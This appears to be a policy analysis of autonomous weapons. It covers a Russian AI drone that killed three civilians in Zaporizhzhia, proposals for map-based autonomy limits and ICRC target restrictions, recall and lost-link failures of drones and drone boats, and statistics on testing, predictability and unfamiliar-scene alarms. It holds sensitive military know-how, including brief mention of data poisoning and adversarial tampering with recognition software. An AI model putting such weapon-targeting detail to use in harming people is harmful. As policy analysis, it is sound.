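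The newspaper's reporters photographed wreckage from two other drones, and the people who examined the drone that killed the three were Ukrainian. Still, the missing antennas, the radio silence and the code all indicate that nobody was steering it.

Russian operators launched the drone towards a particular petrol station. The software was to choose the exact aim point, and its makers had trained it to recognise objects such as propane tanks. According to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia Jetson Orin-guided Russian AI drone killed three civilians in Ukraine*, the drone failed to clear an apartment building before reaching its target, hit a wall and exploded near people sheltering below. The Insider names the dead as Tetiana Bubynets, a 19-year-old student, Oleksii Svirin, 41, and Roman Karpii, 48.

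Kateryna Bondar of CSIS accurately called this the first documented case of a Russian drone with fully autonomous targeting killing civilians. But the software's choice of aim point did not cause the deaths, since the drone could have hit the same wall if an operator had marked a propane tank before launch. A pilot with a live link might have steered round the building.

A shorter time window would probably not have saved them, since people may be at or near a city petrol station at any hour. Limiting the number of attacks would not have helped either, because one drone was enough. There was also little room to narrow the location, because the destination was already very small.

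A target profile restricted to military equipment would have made a difference, because it would have excluded propane tanks and left the drone nothing to attack at an ordinary petrol station. An area limit that covered the route as well as the destination would also have made a difference, because a drone that fails will come down somewhere along its route, and this route led past people's homes.

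Neither limit stops a commander who wants to attack civilians. Meduza and The Insider do not report any military use of the petrol station. If the station had no military use, sending the drone there was unlawful, whether a person or a program chose the tank as the target.

The strike is also hard to classify under American policy, because the published accounts don't make clear which targets the software could have attacked. The tanks at one chosen petrol station might count as a group that an operator had selected, which would make the drone semi-autonomous. But if the software could also have attacked a similar tank elsewhere on the route, the drone was autonomous.

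### Carey's map of permitted autonomy

In an essay for the Lieber Institute, Michael Carey proposes an alternative to approving each strike. It begins with choosing a "program", which sets the kinds of target a weapon may attack, its rules for attacking them and its level of autonomy. Aegis crews already choose among such programs. Carey thinks choosing a program is not enough for fast attack drones, because the right program may change from one block to the next and jamming may prevent anyone from switching it during the flight.

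He therefore wants to tie the program to a map, in roughly these steps:

1. Each system receives a certified rating for how reliably it can carry out each program.
2. Commanders divide the battlefield into cells and give each one a risk class, a maximum level of autonomy and an expiry time.
3. Staff load the map into the drone before launch.
4. In flight, the drone uses its clock and its own estimate of its position to apply the limits of each cell.
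5. When the time runs out or the drone crosses a boundary, it switches to its most restrictive mode until someone loads a fresh designation.

In a cell with no civilians or friendly troops, a suitably certified drone could attack a defined class of target by itself for a set period. In a cell with a hospital, only a higher-rated system could do so, and others would need direct human control. Someone would have to sign for each boundary, so investigators could later ask whether that person had classified the cell correctly and whether the drone deserved its rating.

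This plan would be stricter than the permissions in the two cases above, because "everything" is not a defined class of target and a cell in the middle of Zaporizhzhia should have a low limit on autonomy. The plan also makes good use of a drone's ability to apply limits of place and time without a communications link.

Carey admits that the hard part is classifying the cells correctly and keeping the map up to date during the fighting. He also accepts that certification will never be perfect and that commanders will still have to trade civilian risk against military effectiveness. But he expects that commanders can make these decisions carefully and at human speed, which depends on how many decisions they have to make.

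A stretch of front 10 kilometres wide and 25 kilometres deep can be divided into 250 cells of one square kilometre. If staff had to review every cell every 20 minutes, they would face 750 decisions an hour, or about one every five seconds. The work becomes manageable if every cell stays closed to autonomous attacks unless a commander opens it. With ten cells open, staff would face 30 decisions an hour, or one every two minutes.

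Carey thinks AI will probably become better than people at classifying cells, and he would welcome AI-drafted maps provided people still make the designations. But his criticism of per-strike approval can apply to these maps too, because a commander who signs off 250 machine-drafted cells after a glance exercises no more judgement than an operator who approves a queue of targets in seconds.

Navigation errors also limit how small the cells can be. Without satellite positioning, a drone's estimate of its position gradually drifts. If the estimate could be wrong by 500 metres, a cell one kilometre across is useless, because even a drone that calculates it is at the centre might be at the edge. Carey would deny certification to drones whose error is too large for the cell. Matching the ground to stored images, as the Zaporizhzhia drone could, may reduce the error, though probably less well where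 shelling has changed the landscape.

He presents the map as an extension of established tools such as kill boxes, but kill boxes have a less reassuring history than he suggests. The US military published its first joint kill-box procedures in 2005. Fillman and DeFore report that a 2020 review found the main air-planning software could not list a kill box as such in the official airspace order, because its message format dated from 2004. After a new test in 2021, staff still had to track by hand which boxes were open.

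They also note that airspace orders may have changed up to 12 times a day in the opening phase of past wars. Even at that rate, updates would be two hours apart, and in the earlier example the chance of an arrival within two hours was 63 percent. A drone in flight without a link would not receive even those updates. Carey's expiry times would limit this risk only if commanders kept them well under two hours in places that civilians still use.

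### The ICRC's limits on targets

Carey largely lets commanders and certifiers decide which kinds of target are permitted. The ICRC's *Working Paper Submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) proposes fixed limits, which no treaty yet contains. It would prohibit autonomous weapons that are triggered by the "presence, proximity or contact" of people, or that have a target profile representing people. It would allow all others to target only "military objectives by nature", such as tanks, missiles, military radars and warships.

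The main reason for the ban on targeting people is that their legal protection can change quickly. An army may attack an enemy soldier, but not once he is surrendering or too badly wounded to fight. His uniform and body shape remain the same, so a target profile based on them would still match him. The ICRC finds it hard to imagine realistic combat in which autonomous weapons that target people would not pose a significant risk of unlawful killings.

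It also raises concerns about use outside war. Police may use force only when absolutely necessary and as a last resort. A weapon that attacks anyone who matches a profile could hardly meet that standard. Armed groups and criminals might also acquire such weapons.

The ICRC uses a civilian bus as an example of an object whose legal status can change. The bus becomes a military objective while it carries troops, then regains its protection when it returns to purely civilian use. A drone launched while the bus is carrying troops may arrive after it has returned to civilian use, and the bus will look the same. A tank is much less likely to become a protected civilian object during the drone's flight.

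These limits would not protect everyone inside or near a target. A drone could still attack a tank with its crew inside, because the tank, rather than its crew, would match the target profile and trigger the attack. It could also attack a tank parked beside a school. The ICRC therefore also wants states to confine autonomous weapons to situations without civilians, and to limit the duration, area and scale of their use.

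Armies have a serious objection to the ICRC's proposals, because the law already allows them to attack enemy soldiers and civilian vehicles in military use. The ICRC acknowledges that its proposals go beyond existing law. The proposals would bar a drone without a link to an operator from attacking soldiers on foot or a van full of ammunition. An enemy might respond by moving more supplies in vans, which would put civilian drivers at greater risk from weapons that people control. Armies could still attack both kinds of target with piloted drones, but those are the most exposed to jamming.

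An army truck is a borderline case. A model built only for military use could qualify as a military objective by nature. But many armies also drive ordinary commercial trucks, and a drone's camera would show much the same outline whether the truck carried ammunition or food.

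## Recall, shutdown and lost links

A commander who learns after launch that an authorisation was a mistake needs some way to stop the weapon, but a stopped drone can also be dangerous. In two of the three accidents the US Navy had with drone boats in 2025, the hazard was a boat that had stopped. All three accidents happened in tests, with no reported enemy interference.

### The Navy's drone boats

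In May 2025, the Navy was trying to launch 30 drone boats when some rejected their inputs and automatically idled, according to a Wall Street Journal report excerpted in Law in Action's *When Do You Know You Are a Clown?* The Daily Upside's *Defense Darling Anduril Grapples with Military Tech Glitches* puts the number that idled at more than a dozen. The motionless boats endangered other vessels in the exercise, and crews worked until nine the next morning to tow them ashore. Anduril, whose Lattice software ran the boats, blamed a software fault that it fixed before testing resumed, according to Defence Industry Europe's *Anduril responds to reports of failed Altius and Ghost-X tests*.

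On 23 June a support boat was towing a drone boat made by BlackSea Technologies when the drone boat suddenly accelerated, capsizing the support boat and throwing its captain into the water. He was rescued and declined medical attention. Someone had sent the drone boat a command by mistake, according to The Maritime Executive's *New video shows rare drone on drone boat collision off California*.

In July, a drone boat built by BlackSea's rival Saronic stalled off California. While officials were trying to fix its software, a BlackSea boat hit it at speed, rode over its deck and seemed to continue on its course. A person with direct knowledge told Reuters that the June and July accidents both came from software failure and human error, including breakdowns in communication between the boats' onboard systems and separate autonomy software. It is unclear whether anyone ordered the BlackSea boat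 to stop, so the collision doesn't prove that a stop command failed.

A stop command would have helped least in the June accident, when the captain probably had a second or two before his boat capsized. Disconnecting the drone boat's engine before the tow would have prevented the accident without anyone having to react.

### Five ways to stop a weapon

People use "recall" and "shutdown" loosely for several functions that work under different conditions.

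| Method | What happens | What it needs | When it no longer helps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Abort | An operator cancels the attack, and the weapon stays in the air | A link, and time to turn away | When the weapon is too close to miss |
| Recall | An operator orders the weapon back | A link, a position estimate and enough fuel | When it lacks the fuel to get back |
| Return to base | The weapon turns back by itself, for example when its link fails | A trigger, a position estimate and enough fuel | When it lacks the fuel to get back |
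| Self-destruction | The weapon blows itself up | A command, a clock or a position estimate | When people are within reach of the blast |
| Self-deactivation | The weapon makes its warhead unable to explode | A clock, or a battery that runs down | When the warhead has already exploded |

An abort can come too late even when the operator's screen still shows the drone short of its target. Suppose the operator takes two seconds to notice a bus and press the button, and the drone takes another two to receive the command and turn away. In those four seconds, a small drone flying at 100 kilometres an hour covers 110 metres, and a jet-powered one flying at 150 metres a second covers 600. If the bus appears when the drone is closer than that, the drone can't turn away in time.

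How far into a flight a drone can still be recalled depends on fuel and wind. In still air, a drone with an hour's battery must turn back within 30 minutes. If it flies at 100 kilometres an hour with a 20-kilometre-an-hour wind behind it, it travels out at 120 and home at 80, so it must turn back within 24 minutes. Many attack drones fly one way to targets near the end of their range, and nobody can bring them home for much of the flight. Recalling an armed drone also brings its explosive back to the soldiers who launched it.

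Self-destruction ends the flight, but the drone explodes and drops debris wherever it is at the time. Self-deactivation disables the warhead and avoids the blast, but it does not control the flight. The drone can still crash through a roof, and someone must still collect it.

The simplest way to shut down a weapon is for a person beside it to switch it off by hand, which requires no link. Scharre (2023), in *DoD Autonomous Weapons Policy*, points out that the Pentagon's 2012 directive in effect kept people next to the supervised defensive weapons it exempted from senior review. The 2023 version dropped that condition. The military can now put such a weapon on an uncrewed ship without special approval, and the weapon's supervisor then needs a link to shut it down.

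### What a drone does when the link fails

Lost-link behaviour is what a drone's makers or operators have set it to do when it loses contact with the operator. The drone can stop, continue the mission or switch to a more restricted mode.

A drone set to **stop** when it loses its link may land, return to base or crash. This setting is the safest for people near the target, but it loses the most attacks for the army that sent the drone. If jamming cuts the link to 60 of 100 drones, at most 40 can attack. The setting also gives the enemy a reason to jam, because every broken link ends an attack.

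A drone set to **continue** removes that reward. If the operator had already marked the truck when the link broke, the drone finishes an attack that a person chose, with the risks that grow with distance. If not, the drone searches for a target by itself, so losing the link turns a weapon that needed approval into an autonomous one.

In a **more restricted mode**, the drone might keep flying and filming, and even finish an attack on a truck the operator had marked, but not choose a new target. The U.S. Department of Defense set a similar rule in 2012, requiring semi-autonomous weapons on uncrewed craft to be designed so that, after losing communications, they could attack only targets an authorised operator had already selected.

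The 2023 directive does not repeat that sentence, but it still normally requires senior approval for a drone that starts choosing its own targets when its link fails, because such a drone has an autonomous mode. The U.S. Department of Defense also counts jamming and degraded communications among the causes of "failure", whose consequences designers must minimise. It adds that this doesn't mean seeking the lowest possible risk by never engaging targets. A military can therefore follow the directive without setting every drone to stop when its link fails.

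How many drones a restricted mode saves depends on how long the jamming lasts. If a drone can circle for ten minutes while it waits for the link, and interruptions end at random, the formula for civilians arriving in an area also gives the chance that the link comes back in time. That chance is 86 percent when interruptions average five minutes and 28 percent when they average 30. In the second case, most of the drones are lost, much as if they had been set to stop. Front-line jamming may well be closer to the second case, and a circling drone is also easier to shoot down.

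### The sea drone that reached Constanța

On the afternoon of 4 June 2026, Ukraine lost contact with four Sargan-3000 sea drones near Sevastopol, about 250 kilometres from the Romanian coast. The boats had been heading east, away from Romania. *Ukraine confirms loss of control over four naval drones* (Marica, 2026) reports that Ukraine suspected Russian jamming and could not restore the link. At 10:30 the next morning, one of the drones exploded in Constanța, Romania's largest port, about 500 metres from an oil terminal.

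Nobody was hurt when the drone detonated. MarineLink's *Maritime Drone Self-Detonates in Constanta Port* (2026) reports that the Romanian defence ministry had known of the drone for about four hours. In that time the authorities evacuated the port and moved more than 1,000 people off beaches. The Ukrainian navy says it warned Romania, but it is unclear when. If the ministry first learned of the drone at about 6:30, more than 12 hours had passed since Ukraine lost contact with it.

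The Ukrainian navy said the boat drifted towards the coast. Even if it lost contact at noon, it had at most 22.5 hours to cover 250 kilometres, so it averaged at least 11 kilometres an hour. Black Sea currents are usually far slower, so its engine probably ran for much of the way. Either the boat was not set to stop when its link failed, or the setting did not work.

Romania's defence minister, Radu Miruță, asked for such boats to blow themselves up about 12 nautical miles (22 kilometres) from the Romanian coast if they lose contact (Orlova, 2026, *Romania Pushes for Self-Destruct Protocol for Ukrainian Naval Drones*). That is two hours' travel at this boat's average speed, and it would have kept the blast well away from the port. But the boat has to calculate its position correctly, possibly while jamming affects satellite signals too.

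A timer avoids that problem. If the boat had destroyed itself six hours after losing contact, it would have travelled about 66 kilometres at its average speed and exploded about 180 kilometres offshore. But Ukraine would lose any boat that lost contact for more than six hours, even one that could still have completed its mission. Either a timer or a position trigger could also set off the explosive beside a merchant ship, because neither detects nearby vessels. Sinking the boat with its warhead disabled would reduce that danger but leave explosives on the seabed.

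### Stray drones over Estonia

By early December 2026, Estonia had counted 39 Ukrainian drones straying into its airspace, spread over 12 days. Six of them came down in the country, according to Daily Baltic's *Ukrainian drones have entered Estonian airspace 39 times* (2026). One hit the chimney of the Auvere power plant on 25 March. Defence Minister Martin Herem says the drones may have strayed because of human or technical errors in setting the route, or because of Russian air defences, including electronic interference. He sees no reason to doubt Ukraine's statement that it did not route drones through Estonia on purpose. Thousands of drones attacked targets in nearby parts of Russia over the same period, so the strays were probably less than 2 percent of the total.

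A lost-link setting may do nothing for a drone that follows a programmed route and was never meant to stay in contact, because a lack of contact is normal and triggers no response. A boundary stored in the drone could help if someone entered the wrong route, since the drone could compare its position with the boundary. It would not help if interference had made the drone's position estimate wrong.

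Estonia cannot send a stop command to another country's drone, but it can warn people and try to shoot the drone down. On 1 September, when a drone flew towards Narva, Estonia issued a warning and prepared to shoot, but the drone turned back towards Russia by itself. Another crossed the border about half an hour later, and fighter jets were in the air but did not fire (Myronyshena (2026), in *Estonia, Romania report drone incursions amid Russian and Ukrainian aerial attacks*). Even a warning depends on someone detecting the drone. Herem says Estonian radars detect objects below 100 metres only intermittently, and officials still don't know when the drone whose wreckage was found near Aakre in August arrived.

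Another drone lay in an Estonian field with its warhead aboard until a resident found it. It had probably come down during an attack on Russia on 3 June, and 24 Kanal's *В Эстонии в поле обнаружили дрон с боевой частью* (2026) reported the find on 22 June. A timer that disabled the warhead after a day would have made the drone much less dangerous by the time the resident found it, though it would not have kept the drone out of Estonia.

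### Protecting the stop command

An enemy could exploit any command that stops a weapon by forging it. A false abort would save the target, a false recall would send the drone home, and a false self-destruct order could set off the explosive above the crew that had just launched it. A weapon must therefore check that a command comes from its owner before acting on it. The 2023 directive requires protection against tampering and cyberattack in proportion to the harm that unauthorised interference could cause.

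Stricter checks can also make the weapon reject a genuine command. The only person close enough to send the command may be an ally without the right code. The Patriot battery that shot down the Tornado in 2003 lacked one of the coalition's identification codes, and a stop command could fail through the same kind of lapse. Letting any safety officer stop any boat makes sense on a test range with no enemy nearby but would be reckless in combat, so a system that stopped reliably in tests may be harder to stop in war.

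These checks would probably not have prevented the June accident, because the person who sent the mistaken command seems to have been authorised to send it. Requiring a second step before a towed boat can start its engine would address that kind of error.

### What a stop function can promise

A stop command prevents harm only if:

time until the harm > time to notice + time to decide + time for the command to arrive + time for the weapon to respond

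Engineers can shorten the last two, but noticing the problem often takes longest. In Cummings and Mitchell's experiment, delays averaged 264 seconds when participants missed a problem. A drone flying at 100 kilometres an hour travels more than seven kilometres in that time, so a faster radio would make almost no difference.

Stop commands are most useful against errors that repeat. Suppose ten drones mistake civilian trucks for army trucks and attack one at a time, three minutes apart. If the commander learns of the mistake from the first strike and stops the group five minutes later, the command prevents eight of the ten attacks. Without a link, all ten attacks go ahead unless a limit set before launch stops them.

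Limits on time, area or number of attacks don't depend on anyone noticing a problem. GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), a draft from the UN talks, accordingly accepts self-destruction or self-deactivation as an alternative to timely deactivation, while the US Senate committee bill described in Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026) calls for a means of intervention or termination. But someone has to choose those limits before launch, and a drone with a 20-minute limit can still do a great deal of damage inside its permitted area before the time runs out.

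## Unpredictable behaviour in situations outside testing

Commanders can set sensible limits before launch only if they can predict what a weapon will do within those limits. Tests help, but the weapon may later encounter conditions or objects that its testers never tried, such as snow, smoke, decoys or a different kind of vehicle.

### Reliability, predictability and understandability

*Reliability* is how often a weapon works. *Predictability* is whether people can foresee what it will do in a particular situation. *Understandability* is whether they can tell why it behaved as it did. In *The Black Box, Unlocked*, a study for the United Nations' disarmament research institute (UNIDIR), Holland Michel (2020) combines predictability and understandability by demanding that AI do what people expect, and "for intelligible reasons".

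Suppose one drone correctly distinguishes army trucks from civilian trucks 99 times in 100, but nobody can predict which trucks it will get wrong. Another is right only 90 times in 100 but makes all its mistakes in fog. The second drone is less reliable but more predictable. A commander can avoid nearly all its mistakes by never launching it in fog, so it may be the safer choice for an attack authorised in advance.

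*Predictability and Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems (LAWS)*, an essay from the technology-ethics think tank IEET, argues that traditional standards of reliability are no longer enough for increasingly autonomous machines. It calls a weapon predictable if it behaves as anticipated "within the task limits for which the system is designed", and treats predictability as a matter of probability. This definition works well for a weapon that stays within those limits, but armies also need to know what happens when it goes outside them and whether anyone will notice.

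The more freedom a weapon has, the harder it is to predict. UNIDIR (2023) describes autonomy as a system's latitude in how it achieves its goals. A drone that plans its own route can behave unexpectedly in more ways than one that follows a fixed route. Hardware limits what can go wrong, because a drone can't fly for longer than its battery lasts and an unarmed one can't bomb the wrong target.

Understandability matters most after something goes wrong. British investigators could trace the Tornado's loss partly to Patriot's broad criteria for identifying missiles, because people had written those criteria down. Even an understandable weapon can surprise people, though, and this explanation came too late to save the Tornado's crew. Conversely, engineers may be able to predict quite well from tests how a program will behave without knowing how it recognises a truck.

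The Lieber Institute's *AI, the Box, and the Black* (2026) examines whether an AI process can count as discriminating, in the legal sense, if nobody can explain its outcome. A good test record might be enough while conditions stay the same, but an explanation is much more useful when they change, because people who know what the software relies on can guess which changes will make it fail.

### Why recognition software fails in new conditions

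Engineers train software to recognise trucks using thousands of labelled pictures, rather than writing rules for what a truck looks like. A training program adjusts the software's internal numbers until its answers mostly match the labels. The software learns whatever separates one label from another in those pictures, which may have little to do with trucks. If most of the army trucks stood on sand and most of the civilian ones on tarmac, it may partly be recognising the ground. Tests on more pictures from the same collection would not reveal the problem, but it might show up when snow covers the ground.

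In a common design, the software must also give every object one of the labels it knows. It calculates a score for each label and turns the scores into shares that add up to 100 percent:

share for a label = e^(score for that label) ÷ sum of e^(score) for all labels

Suppose the labels are army truck, civilian truck and tank, and the drone's camera picks up a fire engine, which was in none of the training pictures. If the scores are 4, 1 and 0, the share for "army truck" is about 94 percent. That figure only compares the three labels with each other. It doesn't measure how closely the fire engine resembles anything in the training pictures, so the software can give a wrong label a very high percentage.

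The American advocacy group ARI gives a military example in an April 2026 paper. Project Maven, a Pentagon programme that uses AI to find objects in images, had trained its software on imagery from the Middle East and Afghanistan. After Russia's 2022 invasion of Ukraine, users tried to track refugee movements there, but the software did not work well enough to be useful. They then collected satellite images of Ukraine to add to the training data. ARI gives no accuracy figures, so the example doesn't show how far performance fell or how much the new images helped.

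ARI's further claim that neither the operator nor the software can flag such errors as they happen is too strong as a general rule. People noticed that Maven was failing in Ukraine, and an operator with a clear picture can see that a fire engine is not an army truck. The claim is much closer to the truth for a drone that attacks without a link, or for an operator who sees only a smudge inside a green box.

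An AI weapon's performance can also decline without any change to its software, because the conditions around it change. A drone that worked in June may work badly in November, after leaves have fallen or an army has repainted its trucks. *Military AI Needs Technically-Informed Regulation to Safeguard AI Research and its Applications* (Simmons-Edler, Dong and colleagues, 2025) lists this "drift" among the risks of AI weapons, along with misclassified targets in unfamiliar conditions. UNIDIR's *AI in the Military Domain* (2025) also warns that poor, scarce or biased data may produce unpredictable and harmful outcomes.

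Generative AI, the technology behind chatbots, may also help to choose targets. *The Risks of Integrating Generative AI into Weapon Systems* (2025), a note from the Dutch think tank HCSS, calls the technology immature and brittle, with weaknesses in correctness, reliability and predictability. HCSS accepts that these weaknesses may not matter much for some military uses, but urges care with weapons and the software that supports decisions about them. Some AI companies have refused to let militaries use their models in fully autonomous weapons, citing unreliability.

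### What opponents and other machines add

Enemies, unlike bad weather, can deliberately exploit a weapon's weaknesses. ARI describes two ways to do this. One is data poisoning, which means tampering with the training pictures so that the software learns a mistake before deployment. The other is altering an object so that the software misreads it. For example, researchers have put tape on a stop sign and made recognition software classify it as a speed limit sign, although a person would still recognise it as a stop sign.

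ARI concludes from such cases that people must stay in or on the loop, because they can recognise tricks that fool the software. This is a good argument for showing operators the original video and giving them time to study it, but it gives little reason to keep an operator who looks mainly at the software's labels.

An enemy can also invalidate a test result. Suppose recognition software fails only on trucks with an unusual load, and one truck in 100 carries such a load. In tests, the software will fail on about 1 percent of trucks. If the enemy finds out and loads every truck that way, the failure rate rises to 100 percent with no change in the software. ARI cites Paul Scharre's warning that opponents can exploit any system whose behaviour they can predict. Commanders therefore want a weapon whose behaviour only their own side can predict, which gives them a reason to keep detailed test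 results secret.

Autonomous machines that work well alone can behave unexpectedly when they interact. Suppose two hostile navies each program their drone boats to keep 50% more boats in an area than the other side has there. One side has 4 boats, so the other sends 6. The first side then increases its number to 9, and the next responses, rounded up, are 14, 21, 32 and 48. Each navy could test its own program and find that it behaves exactly as intended, but neither can test it against the other's program before the boats meet at sea.

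Mismatches can also arise within one side's own systems, as happened in 2025 between the onboard systems and autonomy software of the American drone boats. Testing each part separately would not have been enough to find a fault in how the two worked together.

### What 300 faultless trials prove

Suppose a drone passes 300 trials without a mistake. Its true failure rate could still be about 1 percent. If it were exactly 1 percent, the chance of a faultless run would be:

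0.99^300 = 0.049, or about 5 percent

If a system completes 300 trials without a failure, testers can say with 95 percent confidence that its failure rate is no higher than about 1 percent. This upper limit is roughly 3 divided by the number of faultless trials. Ruling out a rate above one in 1,000 therefore takes about 3,000 faultless trials, and ruling out a rate above one in a million takes about three million. Even rates that low matter for a system like Patriot, whose units could have observed friendly aircraft millions of times in one campaign.

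If the drone fails once, testers need about 473 trials instead of 300 to support the same 1 percent limit on its failure rate.

The result also covers only the conditions that the testers sampled. If 15 of the 300 faultless trials took place in snow, the drone's failure rate in snow could be as high as 18 percent. The overall figure of 1 percent does not reflect this, because so few of the trials took place in snow.

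Testers could list eight conditions that are either present or absent: darkness, snow, rain, smoke, trees, camouflage, decoys and jamming. These make 2^8, or 256, combinations. Testing each combination 300 times would take 76,800 trials, or about ten and a half years at 20 live flights a day. Real conditions also vary in degree, and a blizzard affects a camera very differently from light snow.

Testers can try fewer combinations if they accept a weaker result. Six carefully chosen combinations are enough to include every setting of every pair of conditions, such as snow with darkness and snow without it. Testing each of the six 300 times takes 1,800 trials, or three months at the same pace. This would probably catch a failure that occurs whenever it is dark and snowing, but it could miss one that also requires camouflage. Even testing every combination of the eight conditions could miss a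 failure that depends on a ninth condition nobody listed.

Popular Science's *Autonomous war machines could make costly mistakes on future battlefields* quotes Holland Michel asking how people can be held accountable for a weapon with failure points that nobody could have anticipated with existing tests. In some cases, commanders can still be responsible because they used a weapon in conditions they knew its testers had skipped. That requires a record of what the testers did.

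### A narrow operating envelope and fewer targets

The operating envelope is the set of conditions of place, weather, target and opposition for which a system has passed its tests and received approval. A narrow envelope requires far less testing. If an army fixes five of the eight conditions, for instance by using the drone only in daylight and dry weather, eight combinations remain, and testing them takes 2,400 trials instead of 76,800.

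The army loses opportunities by launching only when all five fixed conditions are suitable. If each condition is suitable 80 percent of the time, independently of the others, all five are suitable only about 33 percent of the time. Commanders under attack will be tempted to launch during the other 67 percent.

An envelope also has to be enforced. Software can check the time, the position and perhaps the light, but it can't easily check whether the enemy has put out decoys. ARI stresses that a system may go from reliable to disastrous performance without anyone knowing. Onboard checks therefore work best for conditions the drone can measure directly, and commanders have to judge the rest before launch.

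The envelope must cover more than recognition. The Russian drone that killed three people in Zaporizhzhia failed to clear an apartment building, and tests of how well it recognised propane tanks would not have revealed this failure.

If the software has fewer types of target to tell apart, there are fewer ways to confuse them. Three types form three pairs that could be mixed up, while 20 types form 190. But the software must still reject everything else on the road. Even a drone that attacks only one model of army truck must ignore fire engines and cement mixers.

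Choosing targets with a distinctive signature, such as a military radar's signal, helps more than shortening the list of permitted targets. Some people would go further and allow fully autonomous weapons to attack only other machines. Holland Michel objects that a weapon with incomplete data about a building could still target the people inside. The restriction puts fewer people at risk, but doesn't remove the need to test how well the weapon recognises targets and to check the surroundings.

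### Alarms for unfamiliar scenes

A drone could also carry software that recognises when a scene is unlike its training pictures and raises an alarm. Suppose it sees 1,000 scenes, 20 of which are unfamiliar. The alarm catches 90 percent of the unfamiliar scenes and wrongly goes off for 5 percent of the familiar ones:

- 18 of the 20 unfamiliar scenes set off the alarm, and it misses the other 2.
- 49 of the 980 familiar scenes also set it off.

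Only 18 of the 67 alarms, or 27 percent, are true. An operator who answers them all will find nothing unusual almost three times out of four, and may start to dismiss them. The alarm is still useful, because only 2 of the 933 scenes that do not trigger it are unfamiliar. That is about 0.2 percent, compared with 2 percent (20 of 1,000) without an alarm.

The results change a great deal if the drone moves somewhere new, even if the alarm works exactly as well as before.

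| Situation | Unfamiliar scenes in 1,000 | True alarms | False alarms | Misses | Share of alarms that are true |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Usual area | 20 | 18 | 49 | 2 | 27% |
| Usual area after heavy snow | 200 | 180 | 40 | 20 | 82% |
| New region | 500 | 450 | 25 | 50 | 95% |

In the new region, nearly every alarm is correct, but operators get 475 of them, and 50 unfamiliar scenes trigger no alarm, instead of 2. The sensible response is then to ground the drones and collect new training pictures. A sudden rise in alarms across a fleet may therefore be more useful to a commander than any single alarm.

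The 90 percent figure is the weakest part of the calculation. Engineers can measure it only on unfamiliar scenes they have collected, such as pictures of snow for a drone trained in summer. Nobody knows whether the alarm will do as well on scenes they did not think of. The figure also doesn't cover mistakes in familiar scenes, and an enemy decoy that closely resembles a real army truck may look familiar.

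A more sensitive alarm catches more unfamiliar scenes but also gives more false alarms. If a new setting catches 19 of the 20 unfamiliar scenes in the usual area but goes off for 15 percent of the familiar ones, false alarms rise from 49 to 147. The army gets one more true alarm and 98 more false ones. This might be worthwhile if each false alarm only makes a drone circle for another minute, but not if each one takes up an operator's attention.

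### The handover problem

When an alarm goes off and a person has to decide what to do next, that person has often been watching other drones and knows little about this one or the easier cases it handled before the alarm. The scene is also likely to be hard to judge, because snow, smoke or an odd angle may hide the same details from a person as from the software.

ARI cites research on how long drivers need to understand the traffic around them when an automated car hands over control. With less than about three seconds, people can't form even a minimal picture of the traffic. Their understanding improves up to about seven seconds, after which extra time adds less. ARI proposes that American law require at least five seconds for a human decision before an autonomous weapon makes a lethal attack, with exceptions for urgent defence and waivers for commanders.

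The driving figures are probably too low for drones. A driver is already in the car, facing a familiar kind of road. An operator with many drones must first work out which one needs help and, like the busiest pilots in Xu's experiment, may know little about the wider situation.

By ARI's own argument, the five seconds required by the rule would also be too short, because ARI says an operator can't properly assess and override a recommendation when the whole engagement lasts ten seconds or less. ARI does call the five seconds a minimum and says operators also need training and good displays, but the legal minimum could become the time operators are normally given.

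If an operator takes only seven seconds to respond to an alarm, and the drone needs two more to receive the command and turn away, the alarm must go off nine seconds before impact. At 100 kilometres an hour, the drone is then 250 metres from the target. A jet-powered drone flying at 150 metres a second is 1,350 metres away. Cameras show the most detail at close range, so the first clear sign that something is wrong may come too late for an operator to intervene.

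It is safer for the drone to break off before sending the operator a request. If it circles at a distance while it waits, the operator may have minutes instead of seconds to respond, and the drone can send the last half-minute of video with its request. This works while the drone is searching and has battery to spare, but not in the last seconds of a dive.

Without a link, no operator can take over, so the army must choose before launch how the drone will respond to its alarm. A drone that gives up whenever the alarm goes off would abandon its attack in 67 of the 1,000 scenes in the first example, needlessly in 49 of them. Armies already lose far more attacks than that to jamming, so a rule of "don't attack if the scene looks unfamiliar" seems acceptable in a drone's usual area. In a new region, the drone would give up nearly half its attacks under this rule, but it is also most likely to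 be wrong there.

### Simulation, field data and frequent updates

Engineers can reply that they can run trials in simulation instead of waiting for ten years of test flights. Simulating 76,800 trials of ten seconds each takes about nine days on one computer, or just over two hours on 100 computers. Drones then collect images in combat of conditions that nobody simulated, and frequent updates apply what is learned to every drone. On this view, the number of situations outside testing keeps shrinking.

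CSIS found that the recognition range of Ukrainian drones grew, which shows that the software can improve quickly during a war. But range is a poor measure of how well the software handles unfamiliar conditions. Maven's users could identify a gap and collect pictures to fill it, though without accuracy figures the case doesn't show whether this remedy worked.

Simulation is most useful for testing combinations of known conditions. If engineers can simulate snow, darkness and camouflage separately, they can also test all three together. The results are reliable only if the simulated conditions are realistic, and a simulation can't include a decoy that its makers have never seen. A few hundred live trials can check whether the simulated failure rates resemble the real ones and expose problems that the simulation leaves out, such as the network failures at OFFSET's final exercise.

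Field data may also miss the most important failures. A drone that attacks without a link sends back no video, and an onboard recorder helps only if someone recovers the wreckage, so engineers learn little about what the drone hit or why. Most of their new training images come from drones that kept their link, on flights where a person could have corrected a mistake anyway.

Updates can also introduce errors. A change that improves recognition in snow may make it worse in fog, so the old 300 trials don't automatically count for the new version. If engineers release a version every week and test each one 300 times, they need 15,600 trials a year. Most of these would have to take place in simulation, with live flights for the most important changes.

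This kind of development needs testers who work alongside the engineers. American auditors reported in December 2025 that Pentagon test policies did not consistently follow leading practices, such as involving testers early. Two Democratic members of Congress wrote to the defence secretary that the policies for the programmes that account for most weapons spending largely omitted those practices (Office of Senator Warren, 2026). They added that the Pentagon had acted on none of the auditors' 13 recommendations by August 2026.

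Shared records of failures could also help one service learn from another's mistakes, provided that units report even embarrassing failures. The Senate committee bill described by the Arms Control Association would set up a repository of system failures, unintended behaviour and near misses. Near misses are particularly valuable because they are more common than deaths and leave more witnesses.

### The Pentagon's test office

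Congress created the office of the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation in 1983, after scandals that included failed tests of the Sergeant York anti-aircraft gun. The office oversees the armed services' tests and reports to both the defence secretary and Congress on whether weapons work in realistic conditions. It is therefore well placed to check whether a system that passed 300 trials without a fault was tested in conditions such as snow.

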